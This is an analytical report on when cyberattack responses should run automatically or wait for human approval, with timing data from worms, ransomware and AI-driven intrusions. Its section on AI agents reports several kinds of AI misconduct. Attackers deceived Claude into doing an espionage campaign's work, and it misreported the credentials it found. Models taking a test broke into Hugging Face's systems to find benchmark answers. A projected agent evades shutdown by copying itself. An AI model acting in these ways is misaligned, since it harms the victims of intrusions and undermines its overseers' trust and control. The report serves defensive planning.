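# Automatic or human-approved responses to escalating cyberattacks: how to decide and how to test the choice

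## Automatic, pre-authorised and human-approved responses to cyberattack

A cyberattack is a deliberate act that uses computers to disrupt, alter or destroy other people's computer systems or the data on them. States, and the companies that run essential services such as electricity and water, can decide before an attack how they will respond. They can let software carry out some responses within seconds of a warning, or have it prepare them and wait for a person's approval. A fast response may save a network, but it may also cut off a town's electricity because of a mistaken warning or attack a bystander's computer.

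In an invented case, two countries are in a military crisis, and one country's electricity grid operator finds software spreading through its network and erasing the data on each computer it reaches. The software takes its instructions from servers that someone has rented from a hosting company in a neutral third country. The rival state is the obvious suspect, but a criminal group could also have rented the servers.

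The operator can disconnect the infected computers, but it then can't see the parts of the grid they monitor. The government can ask the hosting company to shut the servers down, or have its own military hackers disable them without asking the company. The software reaches more computers while people deliberate, but if nobody deliberates, nobody checks whether the warning is right or who else depends on those servers. The operator and the government therefore have to decide beforehand which of these steps can be taken immediately and which need a person's approval. Armed forces face the same choice. After an exercise in April 2026, the US Army was considering giving AI defenders more freedom in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

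### Permission and execution

Discussions of "automatic" response often confuse who gave permission, and when, with who or what then carries out the action. Pre-authorisation is permission given before an event to take a stated action if stated conditions hold. It does not determine whether a person or a machine then acts.

Suppose the energy minister signs an order in January that lets the grid operator disconnect its offices from the network controlling the power lines if data-erasing software appears on more than five of its computers within an hour. In March, this happens. If a shift engineer looks up the order and disconnects the offices by hand, a person has carried out a pre-authorised response. If a program detects the sixth affected computer and disconnects the offices, a machine has carried out the same pre-authorised response. A machine can also carry out a response that a person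 approves at the time. With no order on file, the engineer could call the director, who approves isolating three hundred computers, and a program could then isolate them in a few seconds.

An automatic response is an action that a machine takes when preset conditions are met, without a person approving that instance. Someone has always permitted it in advance, even if only a technician who left the vendor's default settings on.

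US Army Cyber Command, which both defends and attacks networks, separates supervising AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) from authorising them to work unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes staff watching agents do routine work, while a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October 2026 the command's head described all of the agents' work as still human-in-the-loop. If the board clears a task, the agent will have permission well before it acts.

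People can also authorise responses in advance by scoring outcomes and actions, then letting a program choose what to do. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) built a toy network of four computers, two of which are the attacker's targets. The defender earns 10 points for each step in which both targets stay safe and loses 800 if the attacker takes one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the computers on the way to a target, and 50 for resetting everything. Because the sensors are sometimes wrong, the program has to use uncertain readings to choose the action with the highest expected total.

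Those preferences strongly affect which responses the program chooses. Counting only the 30 for a reset and the 800 for the loss, a reset is worthwhile if it has at least about a 4% chance of preventing the loss. Choosing 800 therefore in effect permits many resets on false alarms, meaning warnings that trigger or propose a response when there is no attack of the kind reported. Booker and Musman chose their figures "somewhat arbitrarily", which is fine for a toy example, but a grid operator would want the figure to come from someone accountable for power cuts. Reading through the program's plan is no substitute for this, because even for simple networks like this one, some of the best plans had more than 100,000 decision points.

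### In the loop, on the loop, fully automatic

The "loop" is the cycle of noticing something, deciding what to do and doing it. With a human in the loop, the software does not act until a person approves. In the grid example, the software lists forty infected computers and shows the shift engineer an "isolate" button. If the engineer is away from the desk, all forty stay connected.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The same list appears, this time with a sixty-second countdown, and if the engineer does nothing, the forty computers go offline. That minute is a veto window, a fixed time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. With a human in the loop, the computers would stay online until the engineer approved the action. The difference matters a good deal at three in the morning, when the engineer may be asleep.

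In a fully automatic response, the machine acts before anyone can stop it, and the engineer finds out from the log. The countdown is also an automatic response, because in both cases no person approves the particular action.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines "on the loop", in the context of weapons, as human supervision "with the ability to override". An override that comes after the action is more useful when the action can be undone. An engineer can reconnect a healthy computer that the software has isolated, but can do very little once it has wiped a server in another country. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed experts about what autonomous cyber defence would need before anyone could trust it. Their list includes controls that let operators redirect or shut down the system, and logs good enough for people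 to review what it did and why.

Other sources use the loop terms inconsistently. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects examples from law and industry, including a scholar who defines "the loop" as any decision process that uses an algorithm. *Humans and Their Impact on Cyber Agility* (Phister, 2012), written at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a human as "on" the loop when the system runs by itself to a decision point and waits there for a person to decide. By the definitions above, that person is in the loop. Phister's human "before" the loop, who prepares courses of action days or months ahead, comes close to pre-authorisation. He also expected a human in the loop to be the least agile arrangement, though he offered this as a postulate.

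Whether a human is in the loop depends on which action is being considered. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, but no human is in the loop when the missile then finds the target with its own radar. Similarly, on the grid, a director who approves "contain the outbreak" makes that decision but does not approve each of the three hundred disconnections that follow. A plan that calls for human approval therefore has to specify which action the person approves.

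The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. For physical weapons, it waives a special senior review when an operator supervises a system that defends a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. Containing a cyberattack inside one's own network seems only loosely similar. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

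### Four stages of escalation

How much freedom a machine should have may depend on how bad things already are. A stage of escalation is a level of severity in a conflict, and four are enough for most plans:

1. An intrusion found. Someone has got into the grid operator's network, and everything still works.
2. Data or services disrupted. The software is erasing computers, or the billing system is down, but the power stays on.
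3. Physical harm to essential services. A city loses electricity, or a transformer burns out.
4. Armed conflict imminent or under way. Troops are about to fight or already fighting, and the cyberattack may be part of it.

The invented attack is at stage two according to the operator's screens. The government, which is also considering the military crisis, may fear it is at stage four. Both assessments could be reasonable given what each knows. The stages describe severity, and an attack can skip one or begin in the middle.

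Working out the stage also takes time. Lin points out in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) that the size of the damage may stay uncertain for a considerable time, while leaders feel pressure to act immediately. Without enough facts, they may assume the worst.

Even stage one, where nothing has broken, is hard to judge. Lin explains that spying and sabotage use the same access routes and security flaws, and differ only in the payload, the part of the software that acts once it is inside. An intruder with a two-way channel to the software can replace the payload, so a program that copies files today may erase them tomorrow. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China. It finds that intrusions that lay the groundwork for a later attack are difficult to tell from espionage, and that scholars disagree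 on whether states would respond to such a discovery with force. Lin also expects a country worried by a crisis to scan its critical networks more thoroughly, and so to find long-unnoticed programs that look like preparations for an imminent attack.

### Four kinds of response

The grid operator and its government can respond in four broad ways. They can contain the attack, which means acting inside their own networks to stop it spreading. They can ask or oblige others, such as internet providers, to block the attacker's traffic. They can disrupt the attacker's systems elsewhere. Or the state can retaliate against the state responsible, by cyber or other means. A counterstrike is any action that disrupts or damages systems outside one's own network in answer to an attack, so the term covers both disrupting the rented servers and retaliating by cyber means.

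Attribution, working out who is responsible for an attack, matters far more for some of these than for others.

| Response | In the grid example | Whose systems it touches | Is it reversible? | Does it need attribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain inside one's own network | Disconnect infected computers | The operator's own | Mostly. Staff can reconnect a computer, but customers do not get back the hours of a power cut | No |
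| Ask or oblige others to block traffic | Providers stop traffic to and from the rented servers | The providers' networks, with side effects for other users of those servers | Mostly. The provider can lift the block | No, though someone must know which servers control the software |
| Disrupt the attacker's systems elsewhere | Military hackers disable the rented servers | The hosting company's, in an uninvolved country | Sometimes. A server may restart, but erased data may be gone | Stopping the attack takes only the right servers; justifying the act and foreseeing the reaction take attribution |
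| Retaliate against the responsible state | Sanctions, a cyberattack on that state, or a military strike | That state's, and perhaps its population's | Sanctions are; destruction is not | Yes |

Lin's main distinction is instead between neutralising an attack and penalising the attacker to make him stop or to deter others. Both are commonly called "active defence", but only penalties depend on identifying the attacker correctly. Sanctions on the wrong country do nothing to stop an attack, while blocking the servers it comes from works whoever rented them.

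Technical attribution relies on clues left by the operation itself, such as reused code. All-source attribution adds intelligence and political context, and Lin describes the result as a judgment that falls short of certain proof. He considers attribution less hopeless than people often claim, but he lists the need for a rapid response, which cuts the investigation short, among the conditions that make it harder. A plan that calls for both instant retaliation and confident attribution therefore has conflicting requirements.

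### Escalation ladders

The four stages make a short ladder, and strategists have used longer ones since the Cold War. In 1965 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out a ladder with 44 rungs. The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965) describes how it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Kahn wanted to counter the idea that escalation would be one unstoppable rush. As the British magazine Prospect explains, he thought the opening stages of a nuclear war might go step by step. He meant the ladder as an aid to thinking, not a rigid template, and his *On Escalation* (1965, reissued 2010) has a whole chapter on the metaphor's defects.

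It is not obvious which rung of such a ladder a cyberattack belongs on. Manzo (2012), at the US National Defense University, suggests classifying an attack by where its intended consequences fall. On that view, software that wrecks a grid operator's computers to cut the power belongs with attacks on the physical grid. Lin thinks the nuclear theories would need extensive changes. The first use of a nuclear weapon would escalate almost any conflict, however it was used, whereas the effect of a cyberattack depends on the target, where it is and what it means to its owner.

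He distinguishes four ways in which a conflict can escalate. In deliberate escalation, one side intends to escalate. Accidental escalation happens when an operation has direct effects that nobody ordered, for example when a tool meant for the rented servers also takes down a hospital's. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes the other two, perhaps by attacking one side's grid and making its rival look responsible. In inadvertent escalation, a deliberate act makes the conflict worse because it affects the other side in a way that was not intended. This type is the hardest of the four to see on an escalation ladder.

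Suppose the government disables the rented servers, regards this as a modest act of self-defence and expects the rival to back off. The rival had also been using those servers to watch for signs of an invasion. Having lost that warning system during a military crisis, it puts its forces on alert. The two governments have judged the same act to be at different levels of escalation. They can also disagree about when hostilities began. Lin notes that a country may date an attack from when the attacker plants a program in the victim's network or only from when the attacker activates it, and that the two sides have good reason to choose differently.

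Tow (2026), in the personal essay *What Kahn Got Wrong*, criticises the escalation ladder for assuming that both sides live in similar enough worlds to read each other's signals in the same way. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) goes further, arguing that the same cyber operation changes meaning with the situation. In calmer times, states may treat it as a release of pressure, since it is temporary, covert and causes no casualties. In an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, states are tempted to use the same capability early and by surprise, which can bring the war forward.

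A planner can rank the four responses by severity and still not know how the rival will rank them. The rival is least likely to misread containment, because it is confined to the operator's own network.

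## Measuring how fast the attack moves

Containment can protect only what an attack has not yet reached. To judge whether a person has time to approve containment, a planner needs to know how long an attacker takes to move from one step to the next.

### Drawing the timeline

A simple timeline has four steps: entry, spread, control of key systems, and damage. Here is one for the grid operator, with invented times.

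| Step | When | In the grid example | What the operator can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Monday 14:00 | An office laptop installs a software update that the attacker has tampered with | Everything that follows, by disconnecting one laptop |
| Spread | Thursday 02:10 | The hidden software starts copying itself to other computers | Infection of the computers it has not reached, and loss of the key systems |
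| Control of key systems | Thursday 02:40 | It gets an administrator's password that every office computer accepts | The erasure of data, though probably only by shutting down the whole office network |
| Damage | Thursday 03:00 | It starts erasing data | Loss of the computers still working, and of any backups stored separately |

The operator then adds its own actions to the timeline. Suppose the first alert appears at 02:12. The operator has 28 minutes to keep the software from getting the administrator's password. If the alert waits twenty minutes for someone to read it, and disconnecting the infected computers takes five, the shift engineer has three minutes to decide. Containment comes in time if:

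time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the attack's next step

Taking the engineer out of the loop removes only the middle term, which would save three minutes here. Getting someone to read the alert within two minutes would save eighteen. If the operator misses the 02:40 deadline, it has another twenty minutes to protect the data but must disconnect far more to do so.

Real attacks often depart from this order. An attacker who has bought a stolen administrator's password, for instance, starts at the third step.

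### Attacks that finish in minutes

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. The Slammer worm began spreading across the internet on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the computers it could infect.

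*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why Slammer spread so fast. The whole worm fitted into one small packet of data, which an infected computer could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for each target to answer, and the number of computers it had infected took 37 minutes to double.

The doubling time determines how much an attack grows while defenders wait. If infections double every *d* seconds, a delay of *w* seconds multiplies them by 2^(*w*/*d*). During a sixty-second veto window, Slammer's infections would have multiplied about 130 times, while Code Red's would have grown by about 2%. The formula only works early on, before a worm starts running out of computers to infect or network capacity, which is also when containment helps most.

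Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. This eased the congestion, which had already contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. It did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable computer before the first block went in. Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defences had to be automatic. They also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to block, since it used a network port that little else relied on. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

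The 2017 NotPetya attack looked like ransomware, but paying could not recover a victim's data because the encryption was irreversible. The attackers hid NotPetya in an update to MEDoc, a tax accounting program. CyOTE (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory programme on the security of industrial systems, dates the update to 22 June and the start of the spread to 27 June. NotPetya hit at least 65 countries, with Ukraine worst affected, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

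The technology chief of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, told Computer Weekly that NotPetya infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers there within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". A stolen administrator's login that worked across the network helped it spread. The administrator had logged on to the server that ran MEDoc the day before to do an inventory, and that login was the first one NotPetya stole. Microsoft's *Overview of rapid cyberattacks* (2018) reports that the 2017 attacks took about an hour to take down most or all of the IT systems at the global companies its response team worked with.

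Maersk therefore had five quiet days, plenty of time to remove the update if it had suspected it. It then had seven minutes, barely enough for an engineer to read an alert and call the director. Its best chance was arguably to keep that administrator's login off an accounting server.

### How quickly intruders move between computers

In many intrusions, human attackers get into one computer, look around and then move to others. The most recent figures on how fast they do this come from companies that investigate break-ins. These companies also sell protection, so they benefit from alarming figures.

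CrowdStrike (2026) measures attack speed by "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another system. It reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, about 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

On the grid timeline, breakout is the start of the spread, so an operator that wants to lose only one computer would have about half an hour on average to respond. That average is risky to plan around because it doesn't show how many intruders needed less than five minutes. It also leaves out intruders who never reached a second computer, including those whom defenders stopped at once.

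Year-on-year comparisons need some care too. CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions in which a person typed the commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The August 2026 edition also counts automated attacks.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median "hand-off" time of 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This is the time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. It does not measure how long an attacker takes to do damage. The time has shrunk because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's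 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Still, faster hand-offs affect which alerts deserve attention. When a hand-off took eight hours, staff could leave a minor malware warning until morning. Kutscher now advises treating such warnings as a sign that a second, more dangerous group is about to arrive.

### What AI agents have changed

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Its members had convinced Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

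Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets. Claude then mapped a target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. A person read the findings and approved the attack. In Anthropic's example of this sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another example, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

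The attackers had a human approve their most consequential steps, and each approval took only minutes. They could decide quickly because a wrong approval would have done them little harm, whereas a grid operator's wrong approval could cut off power to a town.

People also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a commentary by the AI security testing firm Irregular, argues that this checking slowed the campaign. It also points out that each step on its own looked like routine work by a busy engineer. An automatic response that judges one command at a time would have had little to react to.

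Other attackers have since adopted the same way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One criminal operation went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer did. Blocking a known malicious program may therefore delay an attacker for less time than it used to. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

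Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which one person directed a group of AI agents. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the intrusion took under ten hours and estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The agents mapped the network, searched the victim's code for passwords and took over the system that stored its most sensitive credentials. They also tried to plant a back door in the files that define the victim's cloud systems, but a control that restricts changes to those files blocked the attempt.

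The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how an agent's attack can look on a timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the steps:

- **Entry:** a malicious dataset ran code on a computer that processes datasets.
- **Control:** the agent gained deeper access to that machine and collected credentials for the company's cloud systems.
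- **Spread:** over a weekend, it used them to move into several internal groups of servers.

The first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). There were about 17,600 actions, most of them in a single day. The agent was inside Hugging Face's own systems for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's account, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

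That was long enough for a person to approve almost any response. Hugging Face caught the intrusion when a language model sorting its security alerts connected several signals. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that at least some of the delay was in noticing the intrusion.

Identifying the intruder took longer. When Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. The intrusion came from OpenAI models that were taking a test. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. A government that suffered the same intrusion during a military crisis might well have suspected its rival.

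### Is "machine speed" new?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that the current talk of "machine speed" is marketing. He points out that attackers have automated their work for decades, and that the Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. He considers language models one of the slowest forms of automation, because WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Most criminals buy ready-made tools and have little reason to build their own with AI. He holds that established defences, none of which requires AI, can prevent even the fastest attacks.

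He is right about raw speed. Slammer took ten minutes and NotPetya took seven at Maersk, while the AI intrusions took hours or days. But worms are the wrong comparison for much of what agents do. Slammer repeated one attack that worked only on computers with one particular flaw. Agents do work that used to need skilled people, such as making sense of an unfamiliar network and finding out which passwords open which systems. Ten hours is fast compared with two weeks for human teams.

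In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a US Army Cyber Institute paper, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) note that one person can deploy automated attacks with very little infrastructure, whereas an organisation has to integrate automated defences with its systems, test them and coordinate their use. This difference would be another reason for concern even if agents stayed slower than worms.

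The evidence on how many attackers use AI is mixed. Hutchins says most do not yet. Anthropic finds AI-run operations among all sorts of attackers, but it studied people who misused its own models. Mandiant's investigations cover a broader range of victims, and Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures. This supports Hutchins's claim, at least for 2025.

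His case for prevention is also strong. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind Slammer before the flaw became public, and a restriction on file changes stopped one of the agents' steps in the Unit 42 case. Slammer still infected at least 75,000 computers, though, and patching can't stop attackers who exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch. Defenders also have little time once working attack code is published. For flaws with such code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Limiting what each password can open still helps in these cases, but some intruders will get in, and a person or an automated system will have to respond.

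Hutchins disputes the claim that only AI can stop fast attacks. But an automatic response need not involve AI, since a simple rule can disconnect a computer that starts erasing files. Moore and colleagues were asking for automatic defences in 2003. A planner can accept most of Hutchins's argument and still want automatic containment for the attacks that prevention misses.

### Intrusions that last for months

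For many intrusions, responding a few minutes sooner or later makes no difference. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time (how long an intruder was present before detection) was 14 days. For espionage it was 122 days, and in cases involving a back door called BRICKSTORM it reached nearly 400. If a spy has been in the grid operator's network for 122 days, a full day of deliberation adds less than 1% to the spy's stay, while detection in the first week would have shortened it by almost four months.

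Late discovery also makes the timeline harder to reconstruct. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. An organisation that discovers an intruder 400 days after the break-in may have no record of how the intruder got in, and without one it can't be sure it has closed that route.

Acting quickly on a slow intrusion can backfire. Disconnecting one computer alerts the intruder, who may have other ways back in. The attacker in the Unit 42 case had used agents to set up several overlapping routes, in stolen cloud identities and elsewhere. Unit 42 therefore recommends cancelling credentials and isolating accounts everywhere at the same time. Defenders have to find all the routes first, which may take days of quiet investigation.

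Lin warned that a slow intrusion can turn into a fast attack if the intruder replaces the payload. A fast attack can also become a slow one. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm could spread in ten minutes and then go dormant, leaving tens of thousands of infected computers ready for later use. They thought identifying such an attack might take hours or days, and that many of the infected computers might never be found.

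AI agents could eventually carry out attacks that are both fast and sustained. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent could plan and run an attack on a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision. It would have to obtain its own computing power and money, coordinate many copies of itself and recover when defenders shut some of them down. Disconnecting the computers it had infected would not end the campaign, because copies running elsewhere could try again.

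A simple projection from past progress suggests that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It assumes that AI's abilities at software and cyber tasks will keep doubling every seven or eight months, and that the tests used to measure those abilities are a fair guide to the skills a real attack requires.

A grid operator that finds a quiet intruder on Tuesday can usually wait until Wednesday for the director to approve a coordinated removal. But it also needs a standing order in case the intruder starts erasing data on Tuesday night.

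## Measuring what human approval costs in time and what it adds

The standing order for Tuesday night could let software disconnect the infected computers at once or make it wait for the shift engineer's approval. To choose, a planner needs to know how long the engineer takes and how often the engineer would stop a mistake. A planner can time the delay, but the benefit is harder to measure because an engineer who approves every request may be checking each one carefully or not checking at all.

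### Seven steps from alarm to response

A person's response to a cyberattack can involve up to seven steps.

| Step | In the grid example | What the operator or government can do before a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone reads the 02:12 alert | Set a rota, and an alarm loud enough to wake someone |
| Judge the alarm | Is this an attack, or a contractor wiping old disks? | Keep a list of planned work and a second way to check |
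| Attribute | Who rented the servers? | Little, beyond studying likely attackers |
| Check the law | May the government touch a server in a neutral country? | Most of it, for actions that planners can foresee |
| Consult | Which hospitals depend on the affected equipment? | Agree who must give consent and who only needs to be told |
| Decide | Disconnect, or wait? | Name the person and the conditions, though someone must still judge whether the conditions hold |
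| Carry out | Cut the connections | Nearly all of it, by writing and rehearsing the procedure |

Containment can skip attribution and usually raises fewer legal questions, because the operator is acting on its own equipment. A counterstrike may need all seven steps and, in some countries, a president's approval.

Published timings cover only some of the steps. Noticing an intrusion can take longer than all the other steps combined, since some intruders go undetected for months. Judging can be quick when someone has already prepared the evidence. In one case, attackers using Claude took two to ten minutes to approve an attack. Attribution tends to be slow. Three days after the last recorded action in the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face still did not know which AI model was behind it.

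### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It moves about 100 million gallons a day, or roughly 45% of the fuel the East Coast uses. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted computers on the company's business network and demanded a ransom.

Joseph Blount, then the chief executive, gave Congress the timings in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5:00 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note and told the control centre supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

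Carrying out the decision therefore took about fifteen minutes in a system with roughly 260 delivery points. The hour before that included several steps, from passing on the news to getting ready, and Blount did not say how long each took.

The supervisor did not need Blount's permission, because everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to operators in the field, had "stop work authority" if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk. The shutdown was therefore authorised in advance, but people decided on it and carried it out. Blount told a Senate hearing that the company called the FBI within hours and spoke to the federal cybersecurity agency just after noon (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Waiting for that second call would have kept the pipeline running for another six hours.

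The same hearing shows how long Colonial took to make a decision it had no rule for. The company had rehearsed cyberattacks, but its response plan didn't cover ransoms. It did not decide to negotiate until that evening, after bringing in lawyers and specialist negotiators, and it paid $4.4 million the next day. Its advisers also checked repeatedly whether DarkSide was under US sanctions. Whether to pay criminals is a harder and less urgent question than whether to stop a pipeline, so the lack of a rule explains only part of the difference in speed.

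Stopping the pipeline took fifteen minutes, but service began to return only on the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. Blount described people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with petrol. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since he testified that Colonial had to repair critical business systems before it could restart. It is unclear how long the pipeline could have kept running without those systems.

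The shutdown was meant to keep the attack out of the separate network that controls the pipeline. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers ever reached that network. Blount still defended the decision, saying that even a one percent chance of a breach there justified stopping. At those odds, a shutdown reduces expected harm only if a breach would do at least a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown. Sabotage of a fuel pipeline might be that bad. But the supervisor had little experience for judging the harm from a shutdown, because the whole system had closed before only for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

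Colonial's rule was also a general safety rule. Blount gave the example of an extension cord that someone might trip over as a hazard the company trained staff to respond to. The same authority covered a decision that affected nearly half of the East Coast's fuel.

### What the delay can buy

Waiting is useful only if the missing information can arrive before the decision. Another hour of thought probably would not have helped much at Colonial. The supervisor most needed to know whether the attackers had reached the pipeline controls, and Blount said the company probably did not know that for days. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route, partly to make sure that nobody had attacked the pipe itself.

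On the grid, some useful information can arrive quickly. The engineer may remember that a contractor is wiping forty old computers that night, which isn't recorded in the detection software. The engineer can also phone a substation to check whether its screens have really gone blank. If the government is considering a counterstrike, it might learn by waiting a day that a hospital also uses the rented servers, or that a criminal group rented them.

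Delay also gives the rival government time to explain that it has nothing to do with the attack, or to quietly call it off. It might also lie to gain time, so an explanation is most useful when someone can check it. Both governments need a working channel to communicate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests creating a forum for sharing information through an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

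The best-known case of a person supplying context that an automated system lacked comes from nuclear warning. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Oko could detect what looked like a launch but could not assess whether such an attack made sense. By his later account, Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only the handful of missiles on his screen.

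Horowitz argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. He worries that a future early-warning system might have no watch officer, or one who relies on the machine too much to doubt it.

Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a false alarm that an automatic response would have acted on, but one case can't show how often people do so. Nobody knows whether another officer would have made the same call that night, and Petrov is famous because he was right. Even if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and it is uncertain what they would have done.

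Other cases went the other way. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. (This is Lauren Kahn, who studies military AI, not Herman Kahn of the escalation ladder.)

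In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three aircrew from their own side in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Planners who require human approval are relying on the approver to act more like Petrov, who doubted his system's warning, than like the Patriot crews.

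### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an engineer to approve a needless disconnection because the software recommended it (an error of commission) or to overlook a failing computer because no alert appeared (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

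Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure influence rather than error, since some of the people who changed their answer were correcting a mistake.

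The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues separates good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

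Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this error. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%. These figures are more useful to a planner, who wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes the approver will miss.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is a poor measure of distrust because it appears to include rounds in which people kept an answer the AI had agreed with.

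The study can't establish that military training caused the cadets' better result. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, although the statistical model accounts for this. They took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets do seem to have paid attention to evidence, because they changed their answer nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That description made almost no difference to the public.

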